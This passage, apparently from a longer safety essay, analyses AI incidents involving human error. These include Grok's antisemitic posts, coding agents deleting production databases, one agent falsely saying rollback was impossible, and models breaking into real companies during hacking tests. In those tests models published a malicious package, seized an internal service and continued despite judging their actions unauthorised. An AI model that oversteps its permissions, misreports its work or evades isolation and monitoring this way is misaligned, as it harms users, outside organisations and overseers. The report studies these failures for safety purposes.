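Grok answers people's posts on the social network X, so errors in its instructions become public at once. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, apologised and blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it said was independent of the underlying language model, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

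According to xAI's statement, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'*, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly brought back outdated instructions on how to interpret users' posts. It stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day, although xAI says it noticed unwanted responses that morning. The company then removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

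If this account is right, the old instructions were a latent condition, and an engineer who meant no harm activated them. But Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also changed Grok's instructions on purpose, telling it over the 4 July weekend to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Outsiders can't easily separate the effects of the two changes, and a company in this position has an obvious reason to prefer the accidental explanation.

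Grok had also denied the Holocaust after an update in May. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised checks to ensure that nobody could change the prompts without review. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, US lawmakers asked what had become of those checks. The May change is harder to classify than the July one because xAI's description could fit either a shortcut or sabotage.

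### What could make a bug dangerous

Grok's posts did harm by spreading hatred to a large audience, but xAI could stop them by switching the bot off. The serving bugs at Anthropic mainly wasted customers' time and money. The exposed reasoning has not led to any known accident. Someone defending the trusted-insider argument could therefore fairly say that engineering bugs have not yet caused the serious harm that the argument's third premise rules out.

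The record of known bugs is weaker evidence than it looks, because it mostly covers bugs that somebody noticed. Stray Thai characters are easy to spot, but the exposure of reasoning affected at least three Claude models without changing anything a user would have complained about. It may also have damaged one of the tools that a company would use to find other faults. A bug that makes monitoring look better than it is could make a later, unrelated failure disastrous rather than embarrassing.

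A bug in a model also affects much more work than one careless employee does. An engineer's colleagues may not share her bad habits, so one of them may catch her errors. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so the copy that reviews a piece of code may have the same flaw as the copy that wrote it. Using one model for both jobs increases the risk of common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

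The damage can also be hard to undo. A server setting takes hours or days to reverse, but removing the effects of a training error may require expensive retraining, and the developer may not know which behaviour to look for. The effects can also spread to later models. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, and OpenAI sometimes does the same, according to Redwood. If an older model has learned to leave things out of its reasoning, a newer one could learn to do the same from those transcripts, even if its own graders never had access to its reasoning.

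Mythos Preview may be a case in which training errors made a model less safe to use internally. During its first trials inside Anthropic, the model sometimes gave itself more access than it should have, cleaned up in destructive ways or went beyond its task. The worst of this behaviour appeared in staff's real work, not in evaluations, and Anthropic admits it did not know the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. It thinks the lack of training on such situations was an important cause, and that errors in how staff built the training tasks may also have contributed. It added tasks that penalise the behaviour.

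Anthropic rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models, but says the errors it found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". That seems right. If a bug like the 2019 one flipped the reward only in tasks that teach a future model to ask before deleting files, the model could still do well on most tests, and its users would have little reason to limit its permissions.

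## How do coding agents come to destroy data with permissions their users gave them?

A coding agent usually destroys data by running a valid command, under its user's own account, on something the user didn't want deleted. In the best-documented cases, the user had asked for an ordinary task, nobody had attacked the agent, and the agent had access to much more than the task required.

### How a routine task ends in a deletion

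An agent that runs on an engineer's computer normally works under her account. It can read the files she can read, including any access tokens saved in them, and its commands are often indistinguishable from hers to the services she uses. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes how an agent asked the cloud company Railway to delete a customer's storage. Railway's system carried out the request as it would have for the customer's own scripts.

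The account a coding agent uses usually has more permissions than the task needs. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a search box wants it to edit a few files, but her account may also be able to delete the customer database because she once had to repair it. That permission does little harm while she works by hand, since she knows what the database is for.

Then the agent misreads the situation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes honest mistakes, in which an agent misjudges what a command will affect, from overeager behaviour, in which it understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In an example adapted from the company's internal incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague.

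Finally, the command takes effect within seconds and is often one of dozens in the same session, so the user may not notice it until after it has run.

The agent errs by choosing the wrong target or the wrong remedy, but it can delete that target only because someone, perhaps months earlier, gave its account permission to do so. That excess permission is the latent condition. Without it, the agent would make the same error, but its attempt to delete the data would fail.

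### Three deleted databases and a disputed outage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a software development platform. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change, and SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him every proposed change first. The agent deleted his live production database anyway. The deletion removed 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 on companies, according to an incident database cited in *SNARE* (2026).

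The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version. He tried, and it worked, as his posts in LatestLY show. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, so the dangerous access apparently came with the platform and Lemkin had not granted it himself.

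Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, gives a first-hand account of a deletion in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). He managed both the website and the course platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". Claude had advised him to keep the two separate, but he used one setup for both to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

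Grigorev's state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it, asked Claude to delete only the duplicates, and copied his old Terraform files across. Claude unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform, but Grigorev didn't notice. Claude then proposed `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run.

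The command deleted the database and its automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of student work. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the data 24 hours after the deletion. "This incident was my fault," he wrote. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that he knows Terraform well enough to teach it. But asking him to approve the command would probably not have helped, because he had the same wrong idea as the agent about what the command would delete.

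PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which it did with a single request and a token it had found in an unrelated file. Nine seconds later, the volume and the backups Railway kept on it were gone.

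Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything. The newest backup he could restore himself was three months old. Customers arrived the next morning to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

Crane blamed Cursor, whose rules against destructive commands had not stopped the agent, and Railway, which had not asked for confirmation. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, said that narrower tokens existed but admitted that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to deletions sent by programs.

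When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. That may be true, but an explanation that a model generates after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

The fourth case is disputed. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter said that an AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. A senior AWS employee quoted in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* said there had been at least two such outages.

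Amazon blamed user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It called the claim of a second outage entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

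These accounts conflict over the second outage and over who was to blame, but they may both be right about what happened in December. Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro had deleted anything. Both accounts would fit if Kiro chose a drastic repair and used a role that should not have allowed it. The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, and Amazon has a commercial reason to blame the user because it sells Kiro.

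| Case | Agent's error | Human decision that let it matter | What restored the data or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Changed live data during a freeze | Replit let development work reach the live database | Replit's rollback |
| DataTalks.Club | Ran a deletion with the wrong state file | Grigorev put two projects in one setup and let the agent run deletions | A snapshot only AWS could see |
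| PocketOS | Guessed what a deletion would affect, and used a token it had found | Railway issued a token with account-wide powers, and Crane left it in a file | Railway's own backups |
| AWS (sources' account) | Deleted an environment to repair it | Someone gave the engineer's role too many permissions | Not public |

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) points out that in the first three cases, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach.

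### The wrong answer at Meta

In an incident at Meta in March 2026, an agent gave bad advice and a person made the harmful change. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported the incident, and Futurism describes what happened. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval. An employee acted on the answer, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could view large amounts of company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

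A Meta spokesperson replied that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson said the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have avoided the incident if they had known better or done other checks. Meta also said that nobody had misused the data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta had no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

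Meta's reply is mostly fair. The agent did act when it posted without approval, but a person changed the access, and stricter limits on what the agent could delete or configure would not have prevented that. Meta also concedes that one well-meaning engineer could open sensitive data by following a bad answer, apparently with no other safeguard to stop the change. The engineer probably made a rule-based mistake, since advice on an internal forum is usually good enough to follow. Although everyone who gained access already worked for Meta, the company's severity rating suggests that more was at stake than the trusted-insider argument would imply.

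### How often agents cause this kind of harm

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of agent sessions end in lost data. Researchers can count the incidents that become public, but not the sessions in which no data was lost.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 72 caused harm outside a test or demonstration, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. Lost data was the most common harm (32 cases). The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and taking a high-impact action that would normally need someone's confirmation or a tighter limit (21). Incidents without an attacker, including those in tests, rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, though wider use of agents and more reporting could explain much of the increase.

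*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a broader catalogue, has a more even split. Of its 184 records with real harm, 92 were attacks or attempted attacks and 87 were failures without an adversary. It includes cases where an AI system was the target or a person acted on its output, whereas Wang and colleagues count only what an agent did through a tool. As with insider incidents in general, the ratio depends largely on how an incident is defined. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to estimate failure rates.

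Wang and colleagues also built 108 offline reconstructions to test whether current models repeat the reported errors. Nearly all had a control version without the suspected hazard. Five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of control sessions. In the Replit reconstruction, the user asks the agent to repair a search function, and the software's tests happen to use the production database. If the agent runs the tests to check its repair, as a conscientious programmer would, it wipes 1,206 records. This happened in about half the sessions.

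Those percentages apply only to situations built around a known trap, so they are much higher than the rate in ordinary work. But they do show that such incidents can recur, including with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, did harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of the reconstructions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. Better models seem to avoid some of the traps but not all.

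Most of what goes wrong in everyday use is less dramatic. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions. In 10.2% of the episodes where an agent departed from what its user wanted, it did more than the user had asked. Another 2.9% involved operating errors, such as using a wrong path or running a check against the wrong target. Many of these probably wasted only a few minutes of the user's time.

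Kaya and colleagues tested whether agents would use credentials they happened to find, since such credentials played a part at PocketOS. They planted a powerful database password where agents with restricted permissions might come across it. Among trials in which the model saw the password, Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of 70 and Gemma-4-12B in four of 34. The agents mostly did so after the database had refused a request. Both are small models, and frontier models may behave differently, but the experiment shows how an agent can end up with more access than anyone meant to give it.

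### Why approval prompts catch so little

Many coding agents can ask the user for approval before they run a command. This should catch a misreading before it does damage, but users approve almost every request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%, and the company's earlier article on the same feature put it at 93%.

If 98 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A more informative measure comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

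The 13.6% figure may understate how well people protect their own data, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than Grigorev or Crane. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, because it was explaining why it would let a classifier approve commands in the user's place. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, and low stakes alone would not obviously cause it.

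Many users have stopped reviewing commands. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. Users look more closely at plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger, but a plan is also easier to judge than a line of code in the middle of a task.

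Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as harmful as deleting production data, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. The users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions from sessions at Anthropic, often because it treated a vague instruction such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to something drastic.

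*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off approvals for their coding agents because the interruptions slowed them down. The developers' working environments also contained credentials for production databases, and two of the agents deleted tables in production. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost anything and the company did not treat the deletions as security incidents. But nothing in the setup would have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one. Each harmless deletion also makes the arrangement look safer, just as each safe return of the space shuttle made its damaged seals look less dangerous.

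### Careless users or careless defaults?

Some of these incidents can reasonably be called negligent. Grigorev overruled advice to keep his projects separate, let an agent run deletions, and had never fully tested his backups. Users who switch off permission checks have presumably seen a warning. If Amazon's account is right, somebody gave an engineer's role permissions it should not have had.

The same evidence also supports blaming the products. Lemkin gave explicit instructions, but Replit's design still let the agent reach live data. Crane did what Railway's settings made easiest. When 86% of paid testers approve a clearly dangerous command, it is hard to say that someone who does the same falls below an ordinary standard of care. Employers can also pressure staff to use these tools. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon's leadership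 set a goal of 80% weekly use for its coding tool and tracked adoption closely.

The second reading fits more of the cases. Replit and Railway both changed their products, and Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. Those would be odd responses if one careless user had been the whole problem. The first reading fits Grigorev's case better, though the tool he used contributed to the loss by deleting the backups along with the database.

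The distinction matters to a court or an insurer, but much less to the trusted-insider argument, because neither reading involves ill will. An AI developer often makes the agent, sets the permissions and employs the user, so it can't easily blame a vendor.

### When the agent is an unreleased model

Inside a frontier developer, the systems within an agent's reach can include training clusters, safeguards and perhaps model weights. Anthropic's incident log already includes agents that deleted shared code branches, copied an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. The company also lists three actions by Claude that its classifier stopped:

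- It tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
- Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it reached for a role with full control of the whole cloud account.
- After an upload to an internal drive failed, it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

Anthropic does not say whether unreleased models were responsible. Losing the training jobs would have been expensive, but a developer can usually restart a job from a saved copy, whereas it can't take back a published report. An agent with full control of an account could also switch off logging or monitoring, perhaps without any visible damage.

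Recovery is also less certain for a developer that runs its own clusters. Grigorev and Crane got their data back because another company held a copy that their agents could not delete, but this developer has to create that separation itself. If it gives an agent permission to manage backups as well as the original data, the agent can destroy both, as happened with DataTalks.Club's snapshots.

Staff also know less about an unreleased model than customers know about a finished product, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. A more capable model may misread fewer situations, but it can work longer without supervision and find more ways around an obstacle, and its users may stop checking it sooner.

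Rare errors add up for agents as they do for staff. Suppose 1,000 engineers each have an agent that runs 500 commands a day, and one command in 100,000 (an invented rate) would destroy something the engineer wanted to keep. The agents would attempt five such commands a day. Reviewers as attentive as Anthropic's paid testers would let through more than four of them, and a classifier that blocks 89% would miss about one every two days. Many of these commands would destroy something easy to replace, but the others would do as much damage as the engineer's account allowed.

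## What happens when people misconfigure a test of a powerful unreleased model?

Usually nothing happens, because the model works on its exercise without leaving the test system. But in 2026, models from four developers broke into outside organisations' real systems after people mistakenly left tests connected to the internet. The tests measured hacking ability, and developers run such tests with reduced safeguards. Outsiders therefore depend on the test system being isolated, and one wrong setting can remove that isolation.

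### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what went wrong in tests that the security company Irregular built for Anthropic. Irregular's staff count as insiders here because they worked for a partner with authorised access to Anthropic's models.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. In fact it did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Three models got into the systems of three real organisations:

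- Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company whose name matched the web domain of a real one. In four runs it struggled to reach the simulated company, found the real one online and broke in. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 read setup instructions that told a fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Claude used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's infrastructure.
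- An internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It then worked out that the system was real and stopped.

Claude used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In September Anthropic added that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records.

These six runs were among 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, so about one run in 23,500 ended in a break-in. Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but doesn't say how many had the faulty setup. The rate among those is probably higher. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. Even at one break-in per 23,500 runs, if each release involved 5,000 runs, about one release in five would have at least one break-in.

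The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not find them until 24 July, a day after it started looking. It looked only because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

The first search also missed a case. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found that it had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. The total is now four incidents in seven runs, and the oldest went unnoticed for about seven months.

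### What Anthropic and Irregular got wrong

Anthropic lists several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Staff at either company could have tested every route to the internet before the evaluations began, monitored the logs in real time, or reviewed transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. Telling Claude in the prompt that it was online might also have changed its behaviour.

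By far the easiest check would have been to test the connection by trying to load a public website from the test machine. Reading a sample of transcripts would have been a poor substitute, because a random 1% of the 141,006 runs had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six break-ins.

Monitoring is also harder in a hacking test. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that the test's logs are full of attacks by design, so ordinary security software flags almost everything. The attacks on real targets usually came late, after hundreds of steps, and a reviewer could not recognise one without knowing which addresses belonged to the exercise.

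Irregular blames "human oversight" for the use of a real company's name. Its staff normally check that a fictional name doesn't match an existing company or website, but the real domain was little known and they missed it. This looks like a rule-based mistake. The rule that a name is free if a search finds nothing usually works, but it failed here.

The open connection is harder to classify because neither company has said what its staff believed. Irregular says that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use it. A setting that was right for one test could easily have stayed on for another, which would be a lapse. If Irregular's staff thought Anthropic wanted the connection, leaving it open was a mistake. Anthropic's staff certainly made a mistake when they wrote the prompt, because they told Claude something they wrongly believed.

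These errors did harm because of latent conditions. No routine check compared the prompt with the actual network. Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which left little time to check the setup for faults. The usual classifiers were switched off for the test, so safety depended mostly on the network's isolation.

There is no sign that anyone knowingly broke a rule, but the failure as a whole seems better described as negligent than accidental, even if no single employee was careless. Both companies knew that the models would try to hack whatever they could reach, yet apparently neither tested whether the models could reach the internet. That falls short of reasonable care for a security company and a frontier developer.

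The exercise with the unlucky name tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. It did real damage because well-meaning insiders made errors.

Irregular says the problem came from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The fictional company's matching name can explain only the attacks by Opus 4.7. The other two incidents each required an open connection in a different exercise. If Anthropic is right, the fault lay in how people set up or agreed on network access, and renaming one fictional company would not have fixed it.

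### The same fault at Meta, Google and OpenAI

In late July, Irregular, which tested models for several developers, told four of them that their models had breached real systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the four developers disclosed this separately, and that Google was the last to do so.

Meta's case became public in early August. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that one of Meta's models had exploited a security flaw at another organisation during an evaluation. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" by the tester, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*. OpenAI also had a case in Irregular's tests, separate from the Hugging Face breach.

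A spokesperson for Irregular called the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the spokesperson declined to say whether other clients were affected. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of making several compromises sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

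The criticism is fair about the number of victims, since one fault can cause many break-ins. But if Irregular is right about the shared cause, that is worse for the developers than four unrelated faults would be, because the same error by the same supplier got past four separate security teams. A developer that looked only at its own employees would have missed this common-cause failure.

### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face breach

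OpenAI had tried to isolate the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, but its models got past that isolation by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, rather than through an open connection. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems to look for solutions to their test questions. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

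Staff had several chances to stop this earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and accessing the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. The leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their importance.

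OpenAI's technical report describes what happened in between. Many research workloads shared one credential for an internal software service, and on 26 June the models used it to help take over that service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and saw that the models were using the service to communicate and to probe the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

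A week later the service crashed under the models' activity. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it, and they took it offline. They fixed the weaknesses they knew of and removed the shared credential from new workloads. They let the hacking evaluations resume on 7 July, and the models were back on the internet the next day.

| Human act or omission | Most likely kind of error | Reason for the classification |
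|---|---|---|
| Giving many workloads the same credential | Mistake in design, which became a latent condition | The arrangement worked as intended, but its designers did not expect models to misuse it |
| Not passing on the observation from late May | Lapse, or a mistake about its importance | It is unclear whether anyone meant to report it |
| Advising on 27 June that the run need not stop | Rule-based mistake | Signs of hacking are normal in a hacking test, so the usual response is to carry on |
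| Restarting the tests on 7 July | Knowledge-based mistake | Staff repaired known flaws without understanding that the models would look for new ones |
| Not running monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests | Mistake in planning, which became a latent condition | The monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests |

None of these looks like a violation, because OpenAI doesn't report that anyone ignored a known rule. Some may still have been negligent, depending on what OpenAI's procedures required. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart, which suggests the old rules were unclear.

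The advice of 27 June looks worse in hindsight than it probably did at the time. The activity was still inside OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI calls the later attack the first known case of its kind. Stopping that run might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in two weeks later, because the models responsible found a new way out after the restart.

The restart is harder to defend. By then responders knew that models under test had helped bring down an internal service and that someone or something had taken control of it. They responded as they would to faulty software, by fixing the fault and switching the system back on. That works for an ordinary bug, but much less well when the models that exploited the last flaw are free to search for another.

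OpenAI's staff collectively knew enough to be alarmed. In May, the team saw models reach the internet. In June, responders saw models communicate and probe the network, and in July, responders found the takeover. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody connected these observations in time. There is no sign that anyone was hiding anything, so more trustworthy staff would not have helped.

The missing monitors may have mattered most. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may be somewhat optimistic, because it comes from a test OpenAI ran afterwards on its own models, knowing what to look for.

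OpenAI's choice of tasks also contributed. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and some of those may have had no known solution. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with each other during the incident. As in Anthropic's January case, people had given a persistent model an apparently impossible task and no good way to stop.

### Did the staff or the models cause the harm?

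We would expect a human security tester who strayed into a stranger's network to stop and report it. The models mostly didn't, so one could argue that their conduct caused the break-ins and that the staff only provided the opportunity. If so, the break-ins would not count as insider incidents.

In July Anthropic took nearly the opposite view, calling its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its staff had instructed Claude to capture a flag and told it that nothing it could reach was real, so on this account Claude was following incorrect instructions.

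The three models had received the same false information but behaved differently when they came across evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic later replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence to see what would change the models' behaviour.

| Model | What it concluded | What it did | What the replays added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The company was real but must be part of the exercise | Continued the attack in all four runs | It attacked much less often when shown signs that nobody had authorised it |
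| Mythos 5 | The internet might be real, but was probably simulated | Published the package and used the stolen credentials | Stronger evidence changed what it said more than what it did |
| Internal research model | The internet was simulated, then that it was real | Stopped once it realised | It continued in most replays, so stopping may have been luck |

The three models behaved differently, which suggests that staff error alone did not determine the outcome. The comparison is weak evidence for anything more precise, because the models faced different exercises and two of them had only one run each. Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled experiment. It first suggested that newer models might respond better, but the replays of the research model make that less convincing.

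In September Anthropic withdrew its July judgement, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence separately judged that 79% of the pieces pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only 1% of its actions. In replays of one decision point, the model said the target might be real about 11% of the time, rising to 88% when the evidence was stronger, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

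Mythos 5 reliably avoided repeating its upload of the package only when told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays. This revision is more credible than the July version because it reflects worse on Anthropic's product. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report on Anthropic is about AI-assisted research and is separate from that investigation.

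The choice of model can matter a lot even when nobody has misconfigured anything. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In one run, it tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed that run from a certain point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

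So the models' conduct was clearly a cause, but in Anthropic's own incidents the staff's error was too. The models could reach outsiders only because of that error. Anthropic still believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. A model that reliably stopped at the first sign of a real system would also have prevented most of the damage, but no developer had such a model, and the tests were meant to find out how the models behaved.

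The models were more to blame in OpenAI's case. They got past defences that staff had put in place, and some of them described their actions as unauthorised but continued anyway. Staff errors gave the models more time and access, but didn't create the route the models used to reach Hugging Face.

Instructions can also influence the models' choices, though perhaps less than Anthropic first hoped. In July it thought Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope. In the later replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. The original run lasted almost 1,900 steps, and a single sentence is not much protection over a run that long, though a rule in the initial prompt might hold better than a reminder given after the model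 has committed to a plan.

How one divides the blame makes little difference to the trusted-insider argument. Under its third premise, serious harm can come only from ill will or outsiders, but nobody who set up or ran these tests meant harm, and no outsider had taken the models. A defender of the premise could argue that a few hundred exposed records are not serious harm, but that is difficult to argue about the breach at Hugging Face, where the models ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials for production systems. The defender could instead add misbehaving models to the premise as a third source of harm, but then good staff would no longer be enough to make internal deployment low risk.

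## Does screening staff for reliability prevent errors?

Screening can prevent some errors, such as those of a technician who comes to work drunk, but it does little about errors that come from habit, confusion or trust in a colleague. The US military's handling of nuclear weapons is a good test of screening because few employers screen their staff so closely. In August 2007, screened staff loaded six nuclear warheads onto a bomber by mistake, and its crew flew them across the country without knowing it.

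### What the Personnel Reliability Program examines

Staff who handle, guard or move US nuclear weapons must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program PRP Explained* (2025), a certifying official reviews each candidate's security investigation, personnel and health records, and qualifications, then interviews the candidate. Everyone selected is subject to drug tests, and people in certain command-and-control positions also face random polygraph examinations. Supervisors and others must keep observing the person's behaviour and performance after certification.

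The Department of Defense's current manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), states that the program's purpose is to ensure the safety and security of the nuclear deterrent. An earlier department directive aimed for the "highest possible standards of individual reliability". In practice, the tests and records are best suited to finding people who might deliberately misuse a weapon, or who are unfit to be near one because of alcohol, drugs or illness. The review of qualifications and performance partly covers competence, but an official can't tell from a sergeant's file whether the sergeant will read the label on every missile on a particular morning.

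### How six warheads left Minot

In 2007 the Air Force was retiring a type of cruise missile. Staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota removed the nuclear warheads, and B-52 bombers carried the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Each bomber carried two pylons of six missiles, one under each wing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) notes that a missile with a warhead looks the same from the outside as one with a harmless payload, and that the rules allowed staff to store both in the same shelter.

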